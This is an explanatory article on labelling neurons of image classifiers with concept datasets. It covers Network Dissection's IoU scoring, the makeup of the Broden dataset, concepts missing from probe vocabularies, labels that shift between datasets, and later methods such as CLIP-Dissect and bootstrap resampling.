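# Blind spots in labelling neurons with concept datasets

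## How a neuron is given a label from a concept dataset

Neuron labelling techniques attach a short human-readable name, such as "dog" or "striped", to a single component of a trained artificial neural network, to give people some idea of what the network computes between its input and its output. For networks that process images, a common method starts with a collection of pictures in which people have already marked where named things appear. Researchers run the network on these pictures and look for the thing whose marked regions best match the places where the component is active. The best-known method of this kind is Network Dissection, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2017. Its labels are easy to produce and read, but people can easily overinterpret them.

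### Neurons and activation maps

An image classifier takes in a picture's pixel values and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of categories. The classifiers discussed here do most of their computation in convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer holds a number of filters, and a filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the layer's input, multiplies each input value by the matching weight, adds up the products, and usually sets negative results to zero. It repeats this with the same weights at positions across the whole picture. The results form a coarse grid called an activation map, with one activation per location. The output of one filter is one channel, and researchers treat a channel as one neuron, or "unit". AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that much of this research relies on, has five convolutional layers. The fifth contains 256 neurons,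 each with a 13 by 13 activation map.

Training adjusts the weights until the final scores are right. The role of each neuron in between is a by-product that nobody chose in advance, so anyone who wants to find out what these neurons measure has to investigate after training.

The first systematic attempts relied on people to label neurons. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied two AlexNet-type networks, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise kinds of place. For each neuron, they collected the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme on a six-step scale from simple colours to whole scenes. For around 60% of the neurons in each layer, more than 75% of the images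 fitted the name.

One problem with this approach is cost, since every new network needs a new round of workers. The workers also see only images on which the neuron is highly active, so they cannot notice how often the thing they have named appears in other images without activating the neuron.

### The Network Dissection procedure

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the workers with Broden, an annotated image collection. An extended account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), explains that they did so because human evaluation does not scale to networks as large as ResNet, a later design with many more layers than AlexNet. The method runs the trained network on every Broden image, with its weights frozen, and records each neuron's activation map.

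The next step is to decide which activations count as firing. For each neuron separately, the method pools the activations from every location in every image and finds the threshold T that only the top 0.5% exceed:

P(a > T) = 0.005

where a is the neuron's activation at a location drawn at random. Broden has 63,305 images, so a neuron in AlexNet's fifth layer yields about 10.7 million activations, of which some 53,500 lie above T. That is fewer than one location per image. Because each neuron has its own threshold, all neurons fire equally often by definition, however large or small their raw numbers are.

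A 13 by 13 map is far coarser than an annotation drawn on a full-size picture, so the method enlarges the map to the annotation's size. It places each original value at the centre of the image patch that can influence it, then fills in the values between them with weighted averages (bilinear interpolation). The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T make up the firing mask.

Now the method can compare the neuron with a concept. Write M(x) for the neuron's firing mask on image x, and L(x) for the concept mask, the pixels that the annotators marked as showing the concept. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

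IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both masks, and the denominator counts the pixels that lie in at least one. Both counts are summed over the dataset before the division. Broden combines several older collections, and the labels for a photograph from a texture collection don't record whether it contains a cat. The sums for "cat" therefore include only images that have at least one label of the same category, in this case an object label. Firing on any other image doesn't affect the neuron's score for the concept.

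For the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth layer and the 1,197 concepts in Broden, this makes 306,432 scores. Each neuron receives the name of its highest-scoring concept:

label = the concept c, among those in the vocabulary, with the largest IoU

*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating textual descriptions of neurons, writes the same rule as an argmax over the concept set. It notes that this limits labels to the annotated list and each neuron to a single concept.

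Every neuron has a highest-scoring concept, even if the score is close to zero, so Bau and colleagues call a neuron a "detector" for a concept only if the IoU exceeds 0.04. They chose this cut-off mainly to compare whole networks by counting how many different concepts had at least one detector in a layer, and they report that the ranking of networks stays the same under other cut-offs. This is a good reason to use 0.04 for comparing networks, but it does not show that an individual neuron with an IoU above 0.04 deserves its label.

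### What Broden contains

Bau and colleagues assembled Broden ("broadly and densely labelled") from five existing datasets: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD). They added colour labels using software that assigns every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

| Category | Concepts | Source | Mean images per concept | Extent of each annotation |
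|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | DTD | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | generated | 59,250 | pixels |

To merge the source datasets into Broden, Bau and colleagues combined synonyms so that each concept corresponds to one English word, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", left out 29 words they judged too general (such as "machine" for a car), and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

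The category counts in the table add up to 1,376, which is 179 more than the stated total of 1,197, probably because some words occur in more than one category. The code that Bau and colleagues released assigns each word a single primary category, the one in which it covers the most image area. A count in *Net2Vec* (2018), a study that used Broden to look for concepts spread over several neurons, fits this explanation. It lists 682 concepts with pixel-level annotation, while the four pixel-level categories in the table add up to 861, which is also 179 more.

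The data for Broden's 1,197 concepts are thus uneven. More than 500 of the concepts, the scenes and textures, have masks that cover entire images, and the number of examples per concept varies enormously. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field that gives the image total as 63,305, notes that some concepts have as few as ten samples. The sources also contribute unequally. In Broden+, a cleaned-up successor described in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018), 22,210 of the 57,095 images come from ADE and 5,640 from the texture collection.

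### What the score measures

Suppose that a probe dataset consists of 10,000 pixels in all. A neuron fires on 50 of them, which is the required 0.5%. Annotators have marked 200 pixels as showing some concept, and 30 pixels lie in both masks. The union then contains 50 + 200 − 30 = 220 pixels, and

IoU = 30 / 220 ≈ 0.14

which is well above the cut-off, so this neuron counts as a detector. The 9,780 pixels outside both masks do not enter the calculation, and there is a good reason to leave them out. If the score were simply the share of pixels on which neuron and annotators agree, this neuron would get 98.1%, and a neuron that never fired at all would get 98.0%.

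IoU mixes together two quantities that are worth keeping apart:

P(concept | firing) = 30 / 50 = 0.6

P(firing | concept) = 30 / 200 = 0.15

P(concept | firing) is the share of the neuron's firing that falls on the concept. Here 60% of it does, and the other 40% falls on something else. P(firing | concept) is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the neuron fires, and in this case the neuron stays silent on 85% of the pixels that show the concept. The two shares determine the IoU exactly:

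1 / IoU = 1 / P(concept | firing) + 1 / P(firing | concept) − 1

IoU can therefore never exceed the smaller of the two shares, and IoU alone does not show which share is smaller. If the neuron fired on 200 pixels and the concept covered 50, the score would be the same but the shares would be swapped. The neuron would fire on most of the concept, but most of the pixels it fired on would lie outside the concept.

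These shares are commonly called "precision" and "recall", but the literature disagrees about which is which. Zhou and colleagues treat the neuron as predicting the concept, so they call the share of a neuron's top images that fit its name "precision". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the concept as predicting the neuron, so it calls the same share "recall".

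They also give an example of why a score needs both P(concept | firing) and P(firing | concept). In a set of six animal pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), a neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. For the label "animal", P(concept | firing) is 1, because everything that makes the neuron fire is an animal. For the label "dog", P(firing | concept) is 1, because every dog makes it fire. Only "pet" scores 1 on both and therefore has an IoU of 1. Crowd workers who judge a neuron's top images measure only P(concept | firing).

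The highest IoU two masks can reach is the smaller area divided by the larger. In the worked example that is 50 / 200, or 0.25, so a score of 0.14 is more than half of what this neuron could have reached. This limit matters most for common concepts. Every pixel in Broden has a colour, and a neuron fires on about 0.5% of pixels, so a colour that fills more than an eighth of the dataset could not score above 0.04 even if the neuron fired only on that colour.

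This probably explains part of what Zhou and colleagues saw when they varied the threshold. With a looser threshold, more neurons received general labels such as colours and textures. A neuron selective for paintings and another selective for horses both had "brown" as their best match once enough of their weaker activations counted as firing. Zhou and colleagues prefer the tight threshold because it brings out the more specific concept. That choice is defensible, but a different threshold can give the same neuron a different label.

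### Three claims behind one label

ResNet-152, a 152-layer network that Bau and colleagues tested after training on scenes, has a neuron numbered 924 to which Network Dissection gives the label "train". Its IoU is 0.293, the highest among the examples that Bau and colleagues print. Someone who reads "neuron 924: train" could take it to mean any of the following:

- The best-match claim: of the concepts on offer, "train" matches this neuron's firing best.
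- The detection claim: this neuron fires when, and only when, a train is present.
- The function claim: the network uses this neuron to represent trains.

The procedure computes a score for every concept and keeps the highest, so the label is the best match. This holds only for Broden's images, Broden's list of names and a threshold of 0.5%. The label also does not indicate how far the top score exceeds the others. A neuron can score above 0.04 for several concepts, and Bau and colleagues then report only the highest-scoring one.

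The detection claim would require both shares to be close to 1, but the scores are far too low for that. With an IoU of 0.293, at least one of the two shares must be 0.45 or lower. For a neuron that only just passes the cut-off, at least one must be below 0.08. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of such methods, similarly objects that even the best example neurons reach an IoU of only about 30%. Bau and colleagues themselves point out exceptions among their examples from another network, GoogLeNet. A neuron they show as a dog detector also fires on horses, and one they show as an airplane detector also fires on white ellipsoids.

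A low IoU does not refute the detection claim either, because part of the shortfall comes from the size ceiling and from coarse maps whose edges cannot follow an object's outline. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a later study by the same group (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), shows how much difference this can make. The group applied an updated procedure to VGG-16, another scene classifier. They counted 1% of locations as firing and replaced human annotators with a segmentation model (a network that outlines objects automatically), which gave them 1,825 concepts.

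Neuron 150 in the last convolutional layer matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. Bau and colleagues then used the neuron's peak activation alone to separate airplane pictures from others in ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs. This reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The neuron therefore carries a good deal of information about whether an airplane is present, though it does not activate when and only when one is. The second experiment was needed because the IoU alone was not enough to establish or rule out either point.

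The procedure gives no evidence for or against the function claim. A neuron's activations depend on the input and on the layers up to its own. Deleting every later layer, or filling those layers with random weights, would leave every label unchanged, although the network could no longer recognise anything. Oikarinen and colleagues call such a label an "input-based" explanation, which approximates the step from the input to the activation and doesn't cover what happens to the activation afterwards.

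Bau and colleagues, who introduced the method, have been fairly careful on this point. On the project's web page they call the interpretable neurons found so far "just a hint". In 2017 they checked the match between neurons and concepts, using methods that included human ratings of the labels and a test with randomly rotated layers. In the 2020 study, the researchers asked whether a neuron that fires on trees reflects a spurious correlation or has a causal role, and they had to remove neurons from the network to answer this. Others had already reached conflicting conclusions about whether highly selective neurons matter much to a network's performance. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) traces this dispute back to the first reports of object detectors.

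### Later labelling methods

Most methods after Network Dissection change the source of the labels. Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the annotated masks and the IoU score but searched over logical formulas, so that a label can combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Oikarinen and Weng (2023) replaced concept annotations with a model trained on pairs of images and captions, which estimates how well each word on a list fits each image. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) and Bai and colleagues (2025) also dropped the fixed list and used language models to write a free description of whatever activates a neuron most.

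## Concepts missing from the dataset

Network Dissection cannot give a neuron the right name if that name is not on its list of concepts. When Bau and colleagues introduced the method, they warned that a neuron matching a concept absent from Broden "will not score well for interpretability", even if people would understand the concept. They planned to add more concepts in later versions. A longer list helps with some kinds of missing concepts but not others.

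### How a concept can be missing

An unlisted concept has an ordinary name that the vocabulary leaves out. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives an example from a network trained to recognise places. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but the study's 150 concepts, taken from the ADE collection, included neither shops nor shop windows. Annotators could fix this by adding the name and marking shop windows in the images.

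A concept is under-illustrated if it is on the list but too few images show it. Suppose an object appears in only ten images, the fewest that Broden accepts, and fills a tenth of each. In AlexNet's fifth layer, where each image has 169 locations, the object covers a total of about 170 locations. Each neuron, however, fires on some 53,500 locations across the dataset. Even if only half of those are in images with object labels, the IoU cannot exceed 170 / 26,750, or about 0.006. A neuron could respond more strongly to this object than to anything else and still be labelled as detecting something else, because most of its firing would fall on other things.

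Image counts can also overstate how well a dataset shows a concept. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports that in a version of Broden repackaged as image crops, the pictures filed under some concepts do not show them, though the repackaging may be at fault. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the opposite error in annotations from an object-detection model. The model checked each training image only for concepts linked to that image's class. In a sample of other concepts to which the trained network responded strongly, 72.9% were visible in the image. A missing annotation can therefore mean that the concept was never checked for, and a neuron that fires on an unmarked object gets a lower IoU score as a result.

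An unnamed concept has no everyday word. Nobody can list it or mark it in images until someone works out what it is, usually by studying a neuron that responds to it.

### Wrong names and missing names

When the dataset lacks the right concept, a neuron either gets the nearest available label or has no score above 0.04 and counts as uninterpretable. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for combined labels for the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on images of places. The first outcome happened to one neuron, which received the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas concluded that it detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no annotations.

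Suppose, for example, that the probe dataset has 10,000 pixels and the neuron fires on 50 of them, all on vertical rails. Of these, 16 lie on fire escapes, 14 on cradles, 12 on buses and 8 on objects that no annotator marked. The annotators marked 50 pixels as fire escape, 60 as cradle and 60 as bus.

| Label | Pixels in both masks | Pixels in either mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire escape | 16 | 84 | 0.19 |
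| cradle | 14 | 96 | 0.15 |
| bus | 12 | 98 | 0.12 |
| cradle OR bus OR fire escape | 42 | 178 | 0.24 |

Network Dissection would label the neuron a fire-escape detector with a respectable score, although 68% of the neuron's firing is outside fire escapes. If the annotators had also marked vertical rails, and these covered 80 pixels including all 50 on which the neuron fires, the label "vertical rail" would have scored 50 / 80, or about 0.63.

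The same neuron could also end up with no label. Suppose the rails occur on 25 kinds of object, the neuron fires on 2 pixels of each kind, and each kind covers 60 pixels. The best IoU is then 2 / 108, or about 0.02. The neuron is as selective as before, but falls below the cut-off because its firing is spread over too many named things.

Cases like the rails neuron seem to be common. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. For 28 of those 88, or 22% of the whole sample, the words in the label had no obvious connection in meaning, but the things they named shared some visual property. The figure is rough because it depends on people judging what images have in common. A reader is more likely to look for a shared property when the label is an odd list, such as cradles, buses and fire escapes, than when it is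 only "fire escape".

### Human ratings of the 2017 labels

Bau and colleagues compared their labels with names written by people for neurons in an AlexNet trained on places, which gives some idea of how much a limited vocabulary weakens the labels. For each neuron, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. Bau and colleagues kept only neurons for which the raters accepted the human-written name from the 2014 study. They then recorded how often raters accepted the Network Dissection label, and how often a second group accepted the human-written name.

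| Layer | Neurons kept | Human name accepted by second group | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Every neuron in the table has a description that people accept, so a meaningless neuron cannot explain a rejected label. In the first layer, raters accepted about 21 of the 57 automatic labels, compared with about 47 of the human names. Bau and colleagues attribute the gap to Broden, whose colours and textures match only a minority of that layer's neurons well. This explanation is plausible for the first layer, where the gap is 45 percentage points. In the later layers, the gap stays between 20 and 29 points without a clear trend, and some of it probably has other causes, such as the choice of threshold.

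Two neurons in the fourth layer show how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. People labelled one "horizontal lines", and Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". Broden has textures such as "lined" and "banded", but none for lines at a particular angle. It does include crosswalks, which often contain horizontal lines, so this looks like the same kind of nearest-name error as the fire escape. People labelled the other neuron "windows", and Network Dissection labelled it "chequered". ADE does label windows, so the human name was probably available, and the two labels may simply conflict over whether the neuron responds to windows or to any regular grid.

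### Features that people found by hand

The strongest evidence for unnamed concepts comes from detailed studies of single neurons that did not use a concept dataset. Many of these studies used InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in an early layer of this model that respond when an area of fine detail lies next to a smooth area. The researchers had not expected such neurons. To check this interpretation, they generated images that activate each neuron as strongly as possible, looked at the photographs that activate it most, and measured its response to artificial patterns while varying the angle and the difference in detail.

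In photographs, these neurons often fire where a sharp foreground object meets a blurred background, as at the head feathers of a hummingbird. They also fire within a single object, for example where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, so they don't only detect object boundaries. No combination of Broden's masks picks out such places, because the annotators marked what things are and not how sharply they appear. Similar neurons were found in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all roughly a third of the way through the network, along with some candidates in an AlexNet trained on places. Because they recur across architectures, these neurons are unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

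Curves have an ordinary name, but object datasets rarely annotate them. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues examined an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to curves at a particular orientation. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, and the researchers note that someone could easily mistake it for a clock detector. To rule this out, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations, and the researchers also traced which parts of an image excited the neuron. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lists other early features in the same network, including circles, spirals and triangles.

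Goh and colleagues (2021) found a different kind of unlisted concept in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. A mask for the animal would capture only part of what the neuron responds to.

Some features do not show up in single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features, and found curve detectors for orientations that had seemed to be missing from the individual neurons. A better concept dataset would not have helped find these detectors, because the labelling procedure looks at one neuron at a time.

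### A test on neurons with known answers

Nobody knows the correct label for a hidden neuron in advance. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) therefore tests labelling methods on a classifier's output neurons. Each output neuron scores one class, so the class name serves as the correct answer. This answer is imperfect because classifiers make mistakes and an output neuron also fires on some images of other classes.

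Their own method, CLIP-Dissect, does without annotations. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training made these lists similar for an image and its own caption, and less similar for mismatched pairs. CLIP-Dissect runs the probe images through the image encoder and a list of words through the text encoder, which gives a similarity for every pair of image and word. It then records the neuron's average activation on each image and scores each word t:

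score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

B is the set of images that activate the neuron most, and p(t | B) is the probability, according to CLIP, that t fits all of them. The second term lowers the score of words that also fit the top images of many other neurons, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The version that Oikarinen and Weng prefer uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to lower-ranked ones.

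The first test used a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Broden contains the exact names of 267 of them. On these 267 neurons, Network Dissection chose the right name 43.82% of the time and CLIP-Dissect 58.05%, using the same images and the same list of names. Broden has few images per scene, which may explain Network Dissection's errors. Network Dissection could not give the exact names of the other 98 classes because Broden lacks them. If these count as errors, its accuracy drops to 32%.

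A second set of tests, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, separated missing names from missing images. When the vocabulary lacked the exact class names, Oikarinen and Weng used a language model to score how close the chosen label was in meaning to the true one, with 1 for identical text. All results below are for CLIP-Dissect.

| Probe images | Vocabulary | Similarity to true name | Exact name chosen |
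|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 common words | 0.42 | not measured |
| ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.53 | not measured |
| ImageNet | the 1,000 class names | 0.97 | 95.0% |
| Broden | the 1,000 class names | not reported | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | the 1,000 class names | not reported | 46.2% |

Expanding the word list from 3,000 to 20,000 words improves accuracy, but a general list is still far less accurate than one certain to contain the answer. Even with that second list, switching only the images to CIFAR-100 halves the accuracy, though some of this drop comes from the small size of its pictures rather than from missing subjects.

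CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled some neurons whose concepts were absent from the images. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, yet the method named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. In Network Dissection, an absent concept always has an IoU of zero, but CLIP gives every image some similarity to every word. The pictures that most resemble a heron may also weakly activate a heron neuron. In one example, these were pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

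### Masks for any word

CLIP-Dissect treats each image as a whole and ignores where in it the neuron fires. La Rosa and Gilpin's method takes location into account, but replaces human annotators with an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which outlines whatever a user names in text. The user writes a list of concepts, the model assigns each pixel the concept that fits best, and the method uses the resulting masks to calculate IoU. Like Mu and Andreas, La Rosa and Gilpin allow labels that combine concepts.

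The first check was whether machine-made masks are good enough. On a ResNet-18 trained on places, with ADE images, the average IoU for the neurons' highest activations was 0.079 with machine-made masks and 0.070 with human ones. The overall fit was about as good, but the two versions shared only 56% of their concepts in this range. Some of the differing labels were near-synonyms, such as "CD player" and "video player". In other cases, the images shared a visual pattern that the concept list had no name for.

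The method is more useful where no suitable annotations exist. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart, using three approaches. ADE's images and annotations produced labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. A segmentation model limited to the categories in COCO, another common dataset, gave labels such as "bird" and "animal", which don't distinguish species. The open-vocabulary version used bird photographs and a list of species, colours, shapes and body parts.

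Participants in a user study rated how relevant the concepts in each label were to the network's task, on a scale from 1 to 5. The open-vocabulary labels averaged 4.30, the COCO-based ones 2.59 and the ADE-based ones 1.51. La Rosa and Gilpin had drawn the open vocabulary from bird attributes, so almost any concept in it would sound relevant, which explains part of its advantage. When participants rated whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted image regions, the COCO-based labels scored highest, at 3.83, compared with 3.32 for the open-vocabulary ones, probably because participants could hardly dispute the label "bird" on a picture of a bird.

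La Rosa and Gilpin also used the method to repair the label of the shop-window neuron, which was first "trade name, brand name", with an IoU of 0.093. They compared the label with the images, guessed which concepts were missing, added them to the list and generated the masks again. The new label included the added concepts and had a higher IoU. The increase is only modest evidence for the new label, since searching more candidates tends to raise the best score. But the search could have left the added concepts out of the label, so this is a better check than letting a person rename the neuron.

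### What open vocabularies still miss

With an open vocabulary, the labelling model rather than the annotators limits which concepts can be identified. Oikarinen and Weng expect CLIP-Dissect to work poorly on specialised material such as astronomical images, which CLIP handles poorly. CLIP-Dissect also tends to name objects when a simpler property would fit. It labelled a neuron that probably detects stripes "zebra", and one that probably detects blue "underwater", a mistake that human annotators made too. The word lists in these tests contained only single words, so CLIP-Dissect could not use a label such as "vertical rails".

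Segmentation models have a related weakness because they must assign every pixel to a concept on the list, even when none fits. La Rosa and Gilpin saw upright tanks labelled as arcade machines. Adding catch-all entries such as "background" and "other" helps with some models. Patterns are especially hard to label, because many of these models learned from phrases of the form "a photo of a ...", which suit objects better than stripes or textures. Memory also limits how long the list can be. The model computes a score for every concept at every pixel, so 10,000 concepts on a 512 by 512 image would take about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per score.

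Newer methods don't use a list of concepts. The pipeline in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives a vision-language model the nine images that most activate a neuron and prompts it for three concepts that all nine share, each in at most four words. Four words might be enough to describe a property like "sharp beside blurred", but the model would still have to detect that property in pictures of hummingbirds and microphones, and the probe images would have to include pictures that show it.

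If no probe image shows the concept, researchers can make images that do. Cammarata and colleagues found that clear curves are rare in photographs, so they drew their own, and some of these simple drawings activated the curve neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average. This works well for testing a concept that researchers already suspect, but it doesn't help them think of the concept in the first place.

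That matters most to an auditor looking for a flaw that nobody has described. Suppose an attacker has tampered with the training images of a traffic-sign classifier so that a small sticker makes it misread a stop sign. If no probe image contains the sticker, a neuron devoted to it will fire during labelling on whatever activates it next most strongly, and may get a harmless label such as "red". Adding "sticker" to the vocabulary would probably not change this. The networks in the experiments above had no planted flaws, so their results do not show how often labelling would miss one. Mu and Andreas warn in general terms against taking a missing explanation as proof that a network does not encode a concept or a bias.

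In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) search for concepts in the human brain using a procedure that accounts for gaps in the data. For each concept, they estimate coverage from the share of the images they need that they can find in the existing brain-scan data. When the evidence for a candidate region is weak, they reject the region if coverage is good and treat the evidence as inconclusive if coverage is poor. They also generate new pictures of the concept and use a model to predict the brain's response to them. Researchers studying an artificial network could run the new pictures through it directly, but they would still need to decide which concepts to try. Golbari and colleagues took theirs from a list of 260 that ChatGPT wrote.

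## Labels that depend on which images are used

Dataset dependence means that a neuron's label changes when the probe images change, while the network and the labelling method stay the same. This can happen even when the right concept is on the list.

Network Dissection sets a neuron's firing threshold at the top 0.5% of its activations across the image collection, so the threshold varies with the collection. A neuron can therefore "fire" on a picture of a horse in one dataset and not in another, although its activations for that picture are identical. The choice of images also affects the IoU, because it determines how much of each concept the dataset contains.

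### Why the label changes

Datasets can differ in vocabulary. Annotators wrote "autobus" in ADE20K, the scene dataset that Broden calls ADE, but "bus" in Pascal, which has many animals and vehicles. If a dataset has no label for a concept, a neuron that responds to that concept gets the nearest available label, as happened with the vertical-rails neuron described earlier.

Concepts can also differ in frequency. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to horses, less strongly to pool tables, and weakly to everything else. Two probe datasets have 10,000 pixels each, so the neuron fires on 50 pixels in each.

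| | Many horses | Few horses |
|---|---|---|
| Horse pixels | 40 | 2 |
| Pool-table pixels | 100 | 100 |
| Firing on horses | 40 | 2 |
| Firing on pool tables | 10 | 48 |
| IoU for "horse" | 40 / 50 = 0.80 | 2 / 50 = 0.04 |
| IoU for "pool table" | 10 / 140 = 0.07 | 48 / 102 = 0.47 |

With few horses available, the threshold drops until pool tables fill the neuron's quota of firing, and the label switches.

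A concept can be equally common in two datasets but appear in different contexts. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20K's show whole bedrooms. A neuron that responds to rumpled fabric would fire near cats in Pascal and near curtains in ADE20K.

The last cause is sampling noise. Two collections from the same source differ by chance, which can reverse the order of two concepts with nearly equal scores. Using more images reduces this problem but does not remove differences in vocabulary, frequency or context.

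### One network, two sets of labels

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured the effect on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. They ran Network Dissection once with ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). In the network's penultimate layer, 123 neurons passed the usual cut-off of 0.04 on both datasets. These are some of their labels:

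| Neuron | ADE20K label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | car | 0.218 | car | 0.156 |
| 37 | boat | 0.043 | boat | 0.213 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 |

The paper reports 60 neurons with very different labels in its main text but 69 in its supplement, which lists them all. The higher figure, 56% of the 123, is therefore better documented. Neither count includes synonyms, such as "autobus" and "bus", or pairs that differ only in breadth, such as "plant" and "potted plant". Some of the 69 are debatable, such as two neurons labelled "car" on one dataset and "bus" on the other, and one labelled "sea" and "boat", which often appear in the same picture.

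In another respect, the count is too low. It excludes every neuron that passed the cut-off on only one dataset, even though whether these neurons count as detectors also depends on the images used. Neuron 37 was nearly excluded for this reason. It is a boat detector on both datasets, but its score is five times higher on Pascal.

In a further experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched names by using 32 fairly common concepts that have the same name in both datasets. They used TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, with one weight per neuron. For each concept, they learned one direction from ADE20K and one from Pascal. Within its own dataset, each direction was good at separating images that show the concept from images that don't. Yet the cosine similarity between a concept's two directions averaged only about 0.09, where 1 means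 the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Differences in naming can't explain this, so frequency and context are the likelier causes. The low similarity may overstate the disagreement, though, because when neurons are correlated, quite different sets of weights can detect the same concept about equally well.

### Could the neurons simply be polysemantic?

Perhaps neuron 239 responds to both pool tables and horses, but each dataset has good examples of only one. Both labels would then be correct but incomplete.

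To test whether polysemantic neurons explain the disagreement between labels, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the IoU of both labels on both datasets for all 69 neurons. Both concepts passed 0.04 on the same dataset in only 7 cases. Neuron 239 scored 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20K and 0.000 for "pool table" on Pascal. Neuron 384 scored 0.018 for "bicycle" on ADE20K and 0.000 for "washer" on Pascal. They concluded that polysemantic neurons do not explain the disagreement.

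This reply is weaker than it looks, partly because the two datasets use different names for the same things. The Pascal labels "bus", "airplane" and "train" belong to 18 of the 69 neurons and always score exactly zero on ADE20K, where the names are "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". The label "tvmonitor" scores zero for another seven neurons, probably for the same reason. So for 25 of the 69 neurons, the check on ADE20K seems to have used a name that isn't in the dataset. Neuron 257 scores 0.279 for "bus" on Pascal, and its true score for buses on ADE20K could be anything up to 0.042, the score of the winning label "tent".

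Labels also depend on how often a concept appears in the dataset. The neuron in the worked example responds to horses more than to anything else, yet "horse" has an IoU of only 0.04 on a dataset with few horses. When a dataset contains few examples of a concept, a low IoU is poor evidence that a neuron ignores it.

These results don't show that the neurons are polysemantic. A third of the 69 ADE20K labels score below 0.05, so many may be poor matches for neurons whose main concept is rare in ADE20K. Neuron 239 could also respond to a single visual property that horses and pool tables share. A more direct test would compare the neuron's activations on similar numbers of clear horse and pool-table pictures from a new source, using one fixed threshold.

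### Resampling the probe dataset

Sampling noise is the easiest of the four causes to measure, because measuring it requires no new images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the bootstrap. They draw images at random from the probe dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until they have a new dataset of the same size. Some images appear in it several times and others not at all. They label the neuron using this resample, repeat the process 100 times, and count how often each label comes first.

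The method produces a set of candidate labels instead of a single one. Suppose that "horse" comes first in 80 resamples, "dog" in 12, "cow" in 5 and "sheep" in 3. The method adds labels in order of frequency until they account for at least 95 resamples. "Horse" and "dog" account for 92, and "cow" brings the total to 97, so the set is horse, dog and cow. The procedure takes little compute because the network has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

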